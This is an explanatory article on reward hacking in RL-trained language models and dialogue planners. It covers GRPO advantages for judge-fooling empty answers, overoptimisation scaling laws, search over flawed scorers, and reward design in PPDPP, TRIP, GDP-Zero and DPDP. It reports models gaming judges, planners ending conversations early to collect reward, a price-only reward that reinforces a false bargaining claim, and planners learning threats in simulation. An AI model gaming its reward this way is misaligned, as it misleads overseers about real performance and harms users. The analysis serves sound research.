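The same judging error has a much larger effect on some prompts than on others, because GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. Take a group of eight responses to one prompt, where each accepted response earns 1 and each rejected one earns 0. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, the average reward is $q$. The sample standard deviation, which divides the summed squares by seven, is

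$$s=\sqrt{\frac{8q(1-q)^2+8(1-q)q^2}{7}}=\sqrt{\frac{8q(1-q)}{7}}$$

An accepted response therefore gets the advantage

$$A=\frac{1-q}{s}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard prompt where the judge accepts only one of eight responses, $q=1/8$ and $A=\sqrt{6.125}\approx 2.47$. On an easy prompt where it accepts six of eight, $q=3/4$ and $A=\sqrt{0.292}\approx 0.54$. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts on the hard prompt is therefore reinforced about 4.6 times as strongly as an accepted answer on the easy prompt.

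A rejected response gets $-q/s$. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$, the pattern's expected advantage, treating $q$ as fixed, is then

$$\frac{f(1-q)-(1-f)q}{s}=\frac{f-q}{s}$$

Training reinforces the pattern only on prompts where the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's average response. With $f=0.6$, the pattern gains where $q$ is 0.2 and loses slightly where $q$ is 0.65.

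Lyu and colleagues split their problems by how often the untrained model solved them, and exploitation occurred only on the hard ones. In the first ten steps, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted empty answers at the same overall rate on both sets. On the easy problems, training did not amplify even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. But the two sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

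The comparison with the group also explains why a later exploit can replace the first. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, $q$ approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still become more common. In three of the runs with two patterns, the pattern that eventually prevailed began with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. A developer who blocks only the pattern with the highest exposure may therefore just change which exploit appears. In the two runs where the rule blocked a pattern that had previously prevailed, another took over with a delay of 10 or 20 steps.

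### From mathematics answers to conversations

These results come from one small model, 300 training steps and 14 known kinds of empty answer. The researchers planted the flaws, and in the main runs the planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Control runs without the planted answers showed no exploitation. A larger policy might find patterns that nobody has listed, and the threshold of 1.92 is specific to this set-up.

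The study had no simulated users, so applying its findings to dialogue is an inference. The two factors should still matter, since a policy cannot learn from a tactic it never tries. But conversations seldom receive a reward of just 1 or 0, so a developer would have to compare a tactic's average proxy reward with that of other replies to the same user. The measurement would also have to include the simulated user, because if it gives in to a threat, a judge who reads the transcript may give a score that would be correct if a real person had given in.

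Flawed tactics may also be much more common in dialogue than empty answers are in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' starting model already told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not to blame, so researchers would not need to plant unearned reassurance. Difficult simulated users could serve as hard prompts. If most replies leave such a user unhappy, a single flattering reply that pleases the user would get a large advantage.

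### How far optimisation helps before it hurts

The rise and fall in the invented example is a familiar pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

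With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this form from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that training reached at a given distance, so it acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

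Their analysis also indicates which errors to look for. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise and the true score have equal variance, selecting for a higher proxy score raises the true score by half as much as the proxy, on average. With more or less noise, the true score still grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Another kind of error must therefore cause any fall, such as a judge consistently overrating one type of answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as optimisation that increases the bias term.

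*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each retraining helps less.

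Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a missing part, the effect of the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Squaring the number of comparisons roughly doubles the logarithm, so it raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A developer with little data should also allow less divergence. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed the square root of $\log M$ closely, although for the smallest proxy model $\log M$ itself fitted about as well. The result held for best-of-n and for the exp(b × proxy) reweighting in the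 invented example. Aouad and colleagues did not test it on trained policies or with human preferences.

A small KL divergence is weak evidence that a policy is safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence had reached only 0.007.

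### Search at run time

A developer can also use the proxy to choose among the policy's answers without changing the policy's weights, but reward hacking can still occur. Suppose the invented negotiator draws n moves from its starting policy and makes the one with the highest proxy value, a method called best-of-n. It will make a threat whenever the n moves include one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$. The true value rises from 0.44 at n = 1 to 0.54 at n = 4, then falls to 0.40 at n = 20 and −0.10 at n = 100. The peak is higher than the 0.48 that reweighting reached, so the same proxy can do more good under one method than another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, reinforcement learning peaked higher than best-of-n.

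Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the selection method, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection on a flawed proxy gets stronger. Selection can therefore help throughout, help and then hurt, hurt and then help, or hurt throughout. In some of their experiments with trained proxy models, the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, and the best choice was not to select at all. In another experiment, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of its scores. With about 50 or more draws, a softer rule that sometimes chose lower-scoring answers earned about 10% more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring one.

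Search can return only what the starting policy produces. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its starting probability and the number of draws. An exploit with a 1% probability needs 69 draws for an even chance of appearing. The empty answers that Lyu and colleagues had to plant occurred naturally about once in 9,200 responses, so an even chance would take about 6,400 draws. Training can get past this limit because each reward makes the exploit more frequent in later steps. The damage also lasts, whereas search leaves the model unchanged. Wahi adds automatic prompt revision as a third route to exploits. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying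 defects.

Step-by-step search selects candidates by score many times. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the best scores. If a correct step is better than a wrong one by $\Delta$ and the scorer's random error has standard deviation $\sigma$, they estimate that search is sure to help with up to $1+\exp(\Delta^2/2\sigma^2)$ candidates. That is about 8 candidates when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$ and 91 when it is three times $\sigma$, so a more accurate scorer allows search over many more candidates.

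Their experiments with three small models are consistent with this. Keeping four partial solutions and scoring them with a model trained to check reasoning steps improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When the score was the model's own confidence, one model's accuracy stayed level and the others' fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points, though the larger drop had a standard error of 3.4. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) finds that keeping several candidates lets a search tolerate more overrated steps, but the risk still grows with every round of selection.

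The closest parallel to a faulty user simulator comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short action sequences in a simulated environment. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and a fixed rule scored the predictions. The researchers then added errors to the predictions but kept the rule the same. Across all 60 tasks, going from 1 to 75 proposals still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But safe completion fell sharply on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda, it fell from five attempts in ten with 5 proposals to one in ten with 75.

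With more proposals, the robot also chose more unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted to be safe. When the predictions of where objects would end up were noisy, Khattar and colleagues counted 95 such choices when the robot picked from 5 proposals and 161 when it picked from 75. Their selection rule already excluded every action with a predicted violation, and no filter based on the simulator's predictions can remove these unsafe actions. A dialogue system that tries out replies on a simulated user before answering a real one would presumably have the same problem.

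Developers can also use best-of-n selection to preview the effects of training. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy and gold scores were related in similar ways under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Khalaf and colleagues showed that best-of-n with a suitably random n comes very close to the ideal KL-penalised policy. Before training, a developer could therefore sample many replies to each message from the starting policy, keep those with the highest proxy scores, and have people read them. In the invented negotiation, threats make up 1% of an ordinary sample but 63% of the moves chosen from groups of 100. This check would probably miss a flaw that appears once in many thousands of replies, but a long training run might still amplify it.

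## How a dialogue planner's reward is computed

Like the invented negotiator, published dialogue planners choose each strategy from a short list. Researchers usually test them on simulated versions of a few tasks from collections of human conversations, and three of these tasks recur.

| Task | Dataset | Planner's side | Simulated user | Some of the strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price negotiation | CraigslistBargain | Buyer with a target price | Seller with a higher target price | Propose a counter price, disagree with a proposal |
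| Emotional support | ESConv | Therapist | Patient with a given problem, such as fear of losing a job | Ask a question, reflect feelings, give suggestions |
| Persuasion to donate | PersuasionForGood | Persuader for the charity Save the Children | Possible donor | Appeal to logic, tell a personal story |

The reward for emotional support depends most on the judge, because whether a patient is better off is a matter of judgement, while a deal price or a promise to donate is fairly easy to find in a transcript.

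### One conversation in PPDPP

Several later planners adapt the reward of PPDPP, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*. They tested the planner on bargaining, emotional support and a tutoring task in which a pupil translates an English sentence into Italian. The planner is RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to train with little compute. It first learns to imitate the strategies that people used in the recorded conversations, then trains on 1,000 simulated ones. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) fills the other three roles, and its weights stay fixed.

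A turn of emotional support runs as follows.

1. The planner reads the conversation so far and picks one of eight strategies, such as "Providing Suggestions".
2. The system adds a fixed instruction for that strategy to the therapist's prompt. ChatGPT, as the therapist, writes one short sentence.
3. A second copy of ChatGPT plays the patient and replies, also in one short sentence. Its prompt describes the patient's emotion and problem but does not mention the strategy.
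4. A third copy, the judge, reads the conversation and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the patient's issue has been solved.
5. The judge's answers determine the reward and whether the conversation ends. Otherwise the loop returns to step 1, for at most eight turns.

Training changes only the planner, so it cannot discover a phrase like the "Thought process:" that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judge. It can still teach the planner an order of strategies that leads the judge to output "solved" too early. Deng and colleagues set the therapist and patient to give the same output for the same input, so an order that does this with one simulated patient should do it with that patient every time.

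### From ten answers to one number

The paper's appendix gives each answer a value:

- the patient feels worse: −1.0
- the patient feels the same: −0.5
- the patient feels better: 0.5
- the patient's issue has been solved: 1.0

The judge answers ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and the system averages the values. Averaging makes the judge more reliable. In emotional support, its F1 score against human labels was 93.4 out of 100 with ten answers and 88.2 with one.

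An emotional support conversation ends as a success when the average score is above 0.5. This threshold is easy to pass because the third option, "No, but the Patient feels better", is worth 0.5. Nine such answers and one "solved" average 0.55, so the conversation counts as a success even though nine of the ten answers begin with "No". The main text of the paper also accepts an average equal to the threshold, in which case ten answers of "better" would be enough. In bargaining and tutoring the threshold is 1.0, the highest possible average, so all ten answers have to agree that the two sides have a deal or that the pupil has translated the whole sentence.

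The reward for the last turn of an emotional support conversation is the judge's average, whether the conversation succeeds or reaches the eighth turn without success. Each earlier turn has a reward of −0.1, which Deng and colleagues include to discourage long conversations. If the patient feels the same throughout, the judge's average on the eighth turn is −0.5, and the total reward is 7 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −1.2.

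### The printed update formula

PPDPP trains its planner with a plain policy gradient, but the paper prints the update with a minus sign:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R_t,\qquad R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-t'}\,r_{t'}$$

Here $R_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$ to the last turn $T$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which Deng and colleagues set at 0.999. Taken literally, the formula makes a strategy less likely after a good outcome, because it has a minus sign where the standard update, which Lambert also gives, has a plus sign. The slip probably arose because training software minimises the loss $-R_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ by subtracting its gradient. The two minus signs cancel, but the printed formula keeps only one. PPDPP's scores generally rose during training, so the code presumably has the right sign.

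The printed formula also gives the last reward full weight and earlier rewards less, although the text describes $\gamma$ as discounting future rewards. The standard weight, $\gamma^{\,t'-t}$, is 1 for the current reward and smaller for later ones. With $\gamma=0.999$ and eight turns, every weight lies between 0.993 and 1 in both versions, so the difference is negligible. But someone who copied the formula and chose $\gamma=0.9$ would, at the first of eight turns, give the final reward a weight of 1 instead of 0.48.

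### Why a quick ending earns more

Suppose a simulated patient says at turn 2 that it feels better. Six of the judge's answers are "solved" and four are "better", which gives an average of 0.8. This is above the threshold, so the conversation ends. Without discounting, the total reward is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7.

In a second conversation, the therapist first asks what happened and then helps the patient work out what to do. At turn 6, all ten answers are "solved", so the total reward is 5 × (−0.1) + 1.0 = 0.5. This fuller conversation ends with a higher score than the first but earns a lower total reward.

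This can happen even if no model makes a mistake. The patient may have reacted exactly as a real one would, and the judge may have scored both conversations correctly, but the designer's turn penalty still gives the quick ending a higher reward. An additional turn increases the reward only if it raises the final score by more than 0.1. Since the score cannot exceed 1.0, no conversation of more than four turns can match the quick one's reward of 0.7. A conversation that ends at the first turn with a bare pass of 0.55 also gets a higher reward than the six-turn conversation.

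The penalty lowers the returns of the opening moves most, because the return for a strategy includes every later turn. In the longer conversation, the last strategy gets a return of 1.0 and the opening question gets 0.5. The opening move of the short conversation gets 0.7. PPDPP does not subtract a group average as GRPO does, so its update reinforces both openings, but it reinforces the short conversation's opening more strongly.

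A turn penalty is reasonable when the user wants to finish quickly, as someone buying a bicycle may. A distressed person may need the extra turns, so for that person the penalty misspecifies the reward, and even a perfect simulator would not fix this. The error belongs to the judge's term in the earlier split of the gap between proxy and true value, although the language model that acts as judge did not cause it.

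### What a good price leaves out

In bargaining, the reward for a deal is the sale-to-list ratio:

$$\frac{\text{deal price}-\text{seller's target}}{\text{buyer's target}-\text{seller's target}}$$

If the seller wants 100, the buyer wants to pay 60 and they agree on 70, the ratio is (70 − 100)/(60 − 100) = 0.75. The ratio ranges from 0 for a deal at the seller's target to 1 for a deal at the buyer's. The turn penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to a tenth of the distance between the two targets, so in this example another round of haggling raises the reward only if it lowers the price by more than 4.

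The reward does not depend on how the buyer bargains. A buyer who points out a real scratch and a buyer who invents a rival offer both earn 0.75 for a deal at 70. In one of Deng and colleagues' sample conversations, the seller asks 150 for a mattress and the buyer's target is 135. The planner chooses to disagree with the price three times in a row, and the third time ChatGPT writes that 135 is the most the buyer can pay. The seller offers 137.50, the buyer accepts, and the ratio is 0.83. The planner did not write the false statement, but a reward based on price alone reinforces the strategy that produced it. Such a reward also leaves out whether the seller would deal with this buyer again.

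### PPDPP's reported gains

Deng and colleagues compared PPDPP with plain prompting, in which ChatGPT receives the task but no strategy, and with a version of the planner trained only to imitate the recorded conversations.

| Result in simulation | Plain prompting | Imitation only | Full PPDPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining: deals reached | 38.3% | 66.5% | 61.2% |
| Bargaining: average sale-to-list ratio | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
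| Emotional support: success | 76.9% | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Tutoring: success | 69.0% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The average ratio counts a failed negotiation as 0. Among completed deals alone, reinforcement learning therefore raised the ratio from about 0.34 to 0.55, but the planner reached fewer deals. Deng and colleagues expected this trade-off because a seller is less willing to agree with a buyer who pushes harder. In emotional support, the planner succeeded in 10 more of the 130 test conversations than plain prompting did, a gain of 7.7 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points, so the gain is only suggestive.

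These figures come from the same kinds of simulator and judge used to train the planner. ChatGPT plays the user in the test conversations, and the training judge's rule determines whether they succeed. The test cases are new, so the results show that the planner did more than memorise its training cases. But a planner that had learned to trigger early endings would also have a higher success rate and fewer turns on average, both of which the paper treats as improvements.

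The human evaluation is more independent but narrower. Three annotators compared PPDPP's responses with those of three other prompting methods, using 100 conversations sampled from the bargaining and emotional support tasks. Overall, PPDPP won more comparisons than it lost against each method. In emotional support, for example, it won 34% of comparisons and lost 24% against Ask-an-Expert, which consults a second language model about what to do next. PPDPP did better on suggestions (52% to 12%) but worse on comforting (14% to 27%). The evaluation did not include plain prompting, and the annotators judged written responses instead of seeking support themselves.

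Deng and colleagues also checked the simulated users by having two annotators compare single messages from ChatGPT with human-written ones. The annotators found ChatGPT's messages more natural in 49% of comparisons and less natural in 14%. This is good evidence of fluency, although it also shows one way the simulator differs from people. But a training simulator also has to react as people do, including when they are vague, stubborn or hard to console.

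### Search, user models and both together

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, a planner that needs no training. Before each reply to a possible donor, ChatGPT simulates several continuations of the conversation, playing both sides. To score a continuation, the system asks the simulated donor whether they would like to give to Save the Children and samples ten answers, with values from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation. The search then picks the strategy it has tried most often, which is usually one that scored well. GDP-Zero therefore optimises the simulated donor's average willingness to give, separately at every turn, with no penalty for extra turns.

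A single odd reply from the simulated donor could skew a whole branch of such a search. GDP-Zero reduces this risk by storing sequences of strategies instead of exact words and generating up to three versions of the conversation for each sequence. This doesn't correct a tendency that the simulated donor shows in every version.

Crowdworkers also talked to either GDP-Zero or plain ChatGPT, completing 40 surveys about the first and 35 about the second. They rated GDP-Zero higher for increasing their intention to donate (4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.77) and lower for being manipulative (2.29, compared with 2.96). The difference in their probability of donating (0.79, compared with 0.73) was not statistically significant. The search used only ten simulations per turn and still took about 35 seconds, so it put far less optimisation pressure on the simulator than a long training run would.

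TRIP, by contrast, changes the users that the planner meets in training. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes 40 simulated users with different personalities, decision-making styles and ways to resist, such as doubting the charity or pleading their own hardship. Before each turn, a language model also infers what the user wants and may do next, and the planner receives this guess along with the conversation. Training maximises a reward close to PPDPP's: 1.0 for a donation or the sale-to-list ratio for a deal, −1.0 for failure, and −0.1 per turn. In persuasion, the outcome is judged from the simulated user's own report of its willingness to donate. The paper prints the same reversed update formula as PPDPP.

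On a varied set of simulated donors, TRIP succeeded in 55% of conversations, compared with 32% for PPDPP and 9% for plain prompting. When TRIP trained with one fixed simulator instead of 40, its success rate fell to 44%. The researchers then had 20 crowdworkers talk to the systems and collected 50 conversations for each. TRIP did best, but PPDPP did not consistently beat plain prompting; in negotiation, PPDPP reached more deals than plain prompting but needed more turns.

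DPDP combines a trained planner with search. He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Like Human*, use a small model for quick choices and call on a tree search when the model's two most likely strategies have similar probabilities. At each step the search follows the strategy with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b}N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the sequence of strategies so far, $Q$ is the average score of the continuations in which strategy $a$ came next, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ after $s$. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours strategies that have scored well, and the second favours those the search has seldom tried. GDP-Zero prompts ChatGPT for the prior probability $p$, whereas DPDP takes it from its own small model.

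DPDP optimises judge scores at three points. The small model first trains on recorded conversations, where the reward for each turn is the judge's average score. It then trains on simulated conversations in which the search chooses the strategies, and the search can also choose strategies during use. For emotional support, DPDP lowers the value of "feels better" from 0.5 to 0.1. In the first stage of training, a turn after which the patient feels the same receives a penalty of 0.5, five times PPDPP's turn penalty.

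The small model alone succeeded with 90.0% of simulated patients, in an average of 3.6 turns. With search at every turn, success rose to 99.2% and the average fell to 2.1 turns. He et al. call conversations this short "clearly unrealistic" and report that the judge misread the patient's state and ended treatment too early. They add that PPDPP has similar problems, and that the judge's bias affects training rewards as well as test results. Human annotators who evaluated 50 emotional support conversations still preferred DPDP's small model to PPDPP overall, mainly because it gave more advice.

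In bargaining, by contrast, search raised the share of conversations that ended in a deal from 74% to 97% but lowered the average sale-to-list ratio from 0.41 to 0.27. Among completed deals, the ratio fell from 0.55 to 0.28. The researchers suggest that search settles as soon as the benefit passes a set threshold, whereas the trained model learns from the more profitable conversations.

### What later planners keep

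Later work has made success harder to reach. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes LDPP, in which "feels better" is worth 0.1 and the threshold is 0.6. If the judge's other answers are all "better", at least six of ten must be "solved", compared with one in PPDPP's appendix. (The LDPP paper gives PPDPP's threshold as 0.1, which conflicts with the 0.5 in that appendix.) A quick ending still has an advantage on this stricter scale. Six "solved" and four "better" would average 0.64, so with a turn penalty of 0.1 the two-turn conversation would earn 0.54, slightly more than the six-turn conversation's 0.5.

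LDPP trains without a simulated user and learns its own strategies from recorded conversations, though ChatGPT wrote most of its persuasion data. ChatGPT still scores every turn, and the main tests still use simulated users. He et al. observed that LDPP often gives suggestions soon after the patient's introduction without asking for details. They note that this could raise the measured success rate while making the experience worse.

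*Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the simulated user and the judge but adds personas designed for each task. Its planner, UDP, estimates the user's persona during the conversation and predicts how that user will react. In the paper's tests, PPDPP succeeded with 92% of patients who were open to suggestions and 56% of those who were not, which shows why one standard user is not enough. The judge can also answer that the patient has "accepted", which counts as much as "solved".

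In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes four strategies at each turn, and a small network trained on the judge's rewards estimates which will earn the most in the long run. The system also tracks the user's emotions. The paper reports success rates above 94% in fewer than three turns and presents the short conversations as a strength, although the DPDP paper had treated similar lengths as a sign of a faulty judge. Bo and colleagues' 2026 method scores each reply separately, but it too relies on a language model to play the user.

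## What dialogue planners learned from simulated rewards

A planner's success rate with simulated users doesn't show which strategies it came to rely on. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, examined those strategies in four planners: PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP. They concluded that simulated users push planners towards a few strategies, and that planners given the option to threaten or shame people will learn to do so. The evidence that planners narrow their strategies is good for PPDPP and TRIP and mixed for the other two. The evidence on threats and shaming comes entirely from simulations in which the researchers had made those options available.

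The study, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, covers price negotiation, emotional support and persuasion to donate. The researchers ran each planner with three language models: GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B. They standardised the strategies, and a separate language model judged whether each conversation had reached its goal and scored the outcome. For comparison, they also ran two methods without simulated rewards. In plain prompting, they asked the language model for the most suitable strategy, and in ProCoT, they told it to reason about the choice first.

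### Measuring a skew in strategies

Entropy measures how evenly a planner spreads its choices. If $q_i$ is the share of turns on which it chooses strategy $i$, the entropy is

$$E=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

A planner that uses each of four strategies 25% of the time has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. A planner that uses one strategy 96% of the time and a second strategy 4% of the time has an entropy of 0.96 × 0.059 + 0.04 × 4.64, or about 0.24 bits.

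One strategy may be the best in most situations, so low entropy is not necessarily a fault. More variety does not always help either. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o to persuade simulated donors. When they added a description of each strategy to the prompt, entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.72, but the success rate fell from 76.0% to 70.7%.

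Preference bias takes the situation into account. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, defined it using recorded conversations in which each of the human supporter's turns has a strategy label. Whenever a model picks strategy $i$ where the person used $j$, that counts as a win for $i$ over $j$. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests, then gives each strategy a score $p_i$, so that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With the scores of all $N$ strategies scaled to average 1, the preference bias is their standard deviation:

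$$B=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-1)^2}$$

Suppose there are only two strategies, and a model gives suggestions 30 times where the person reflected feelings, and reflects feelings 10 times where the person gave suggestions. Suggestions then score three times as high, so the two scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and $B$ is 0.5. Turns on which the model and the person agree don't affect $B$, so it measures how lopsided the disagreements are, not how many there are. Its maximum is $\sqrt{N-1}$, reached when a model always picks the same strategy.

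This treats the human choice as correct, but the supporters in the emotional support dataset were crowdworkers, and a planner that improved on them by asking more questions would also count as biased. Huang and colleagues say they compared each planner's choices with "contextually appropriate" ones but don't explain how they determined what was appropriate.

Some of their entropy figures are also hard to interpret because the researchers give neither the base of the logarithm nor the number of strategies. The usual list for emotional support has eight strategies, and Nozue and colleagues count ten for the persuasion dataset. The maximum entropies for lists of those lengths are 3 and 3.32 with base-2 logarithms, and lower with natural logarithms. Yet ProCoT's scores reach 3.26 and 4.08. The researchers must have used longer lists or calculated entropy in some other way, so comparing methods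 on the same task is safer than comparing tasks.

The evidence on whether a high preference bias harms users is mixed. In Kang and colleagues' human evaluation of emotional support, ChatGPT had a bias of 1.38, and annotators rated 16.7% of its replies unsatisfactory. Having ChatGPT revise its own replies raised the bias to 1.60 and the unsatisfactory share to 21.2%. A separate planner, trained on human choices, lowered the bias to 0.36 and the unsatisfactory share to 8.0%, but it also predicted the human choices more accurately, which could account for the better replies. Another method of self-revision raised the bias to 1.53, yet annotators preferred its replies to ChatGPT's original ones by 50.5% to 24.5%.

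### How narrow the planners became

These are Huang and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1.

| Method | Bias: negotiation | Bias: emotional support | Bias: persuasion | Entropy: negotiation | Entropy: emotional support | Entropy: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| ProCoT | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 3.84 |
| PPDPP | 1.64 | 1.61 | 2.92 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
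| TRIP | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| DPDP | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.94 |

PPDPP's result in persuasion is the most extreme. Its bias was 2.92, compared with 1.02 for plain prompting, and its entropy was 0.26, compared with 2.08. An entropy of 0.26, in bits or nats, means that the planner chose one strategy more than nine times in ten.

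Across the three models and three tasks, PPDPP and TRIP were more biased than plain prompting in all 18 comparisons. GDP-Zero and DPDP, which search through possible continuations of the conversation, were more biased in 11 of 18. In emotional support, both were less biased than plain prompting with every model. With Qwen-32B, for example, GDP-Zero scored 0.58 and DPDP 0.55, compared with 0.73 for plain prompting. So the abstract's claim that all the planners show significant preference bias is too broad if plain prompting is the baseline.

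Bias and entropy sometimes rank methods differently. With GPT-4.1 in emotional support, GDP-Zero had a lower bias than plain prompting but less than half the entropy. This can happen if the strategy the planner chooses most often is the right one in most situations.

Huang and colleagues suggest that search keeps more options open because it considers a range of strategies at each decision, whereas a trained planner stores its preferences in its weights. The amount of optimisation probably matters too, since GDP-Zero runs only a few simulations at each turn and PPDPP trains on 1,000 conversations. The comparison does not fully separate search from training, because DPDP uses both.

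A language model can also be biased without any simulated reward. ProCoT, which has the model reason before choosing a strategy, had a higher bias than the planner in 12 of the 36 comparisons, including all four for emotional support with Qwen-32B. It also had the highest entropy in every case, so reasoning first led to a wider range of strategies, but its disagreements with the appropriate choice were often lopsided.

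Huang and colleagues didn't measure PPDPP's bias after it had learned to imitate people but before it trained on simulated rewards. Kang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Their RoBERTa planner, the same type of model as PPDPP's, learned emotional support only by imitating people and had a bias of 0.60. PPDPP's bias on that task ranged from 0.80 to 1.95 in Huang and colleagues' later study. This is consistent with simulated rewards adding to the bias, but Kang and colleagues balanced their training examples across strategies, which would by itself reduce bias.

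The study also claims in its conclusion that larger models amplify the bias. The published comparisons use only one model from each family, so they cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between families.

### Changing who plays the user

The role-swap experiment is the study's strongest evidence that the simulator affects what a planner prefers. Huang and colleagues tried each of three models as the system agent that speaks for the planner, as the simulated user and as the judge. This gave 27 combinations per planner, or 324 runs across four planners and three tasks.

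They compared the resulting shares of strategies using a convergence score. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares in two runs and $M$ is their average, the score is

$$1-\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)-\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The part subtracted from 1 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 if the two runs used the strategies in the same proportions and 0 if they had no strategy in common.

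In negotiation, changing the simulated user's model gave scores of 0.2 to 0.4, while changing only the system agent's or the judge's model gave 0.6 to 0.8. In emotional support, changing the simulated user's model gave scores of 0.1 to 0.3.

A hypothetical case with two strategies shows how large these differences are. If one planner reflects feelings 95% of the time and gives suggestions 5% of the time, and another does the reverse, their similarity score is about 0.3. Changing the simulated user can therefore replace one dominant strategy with another. A score of 0.7 is also a substantial change, equivalent to one planner splitting its choices 81% to 19% and the other doing the reverse. The choice of model therefore matters in every role, but most for the simulated user.

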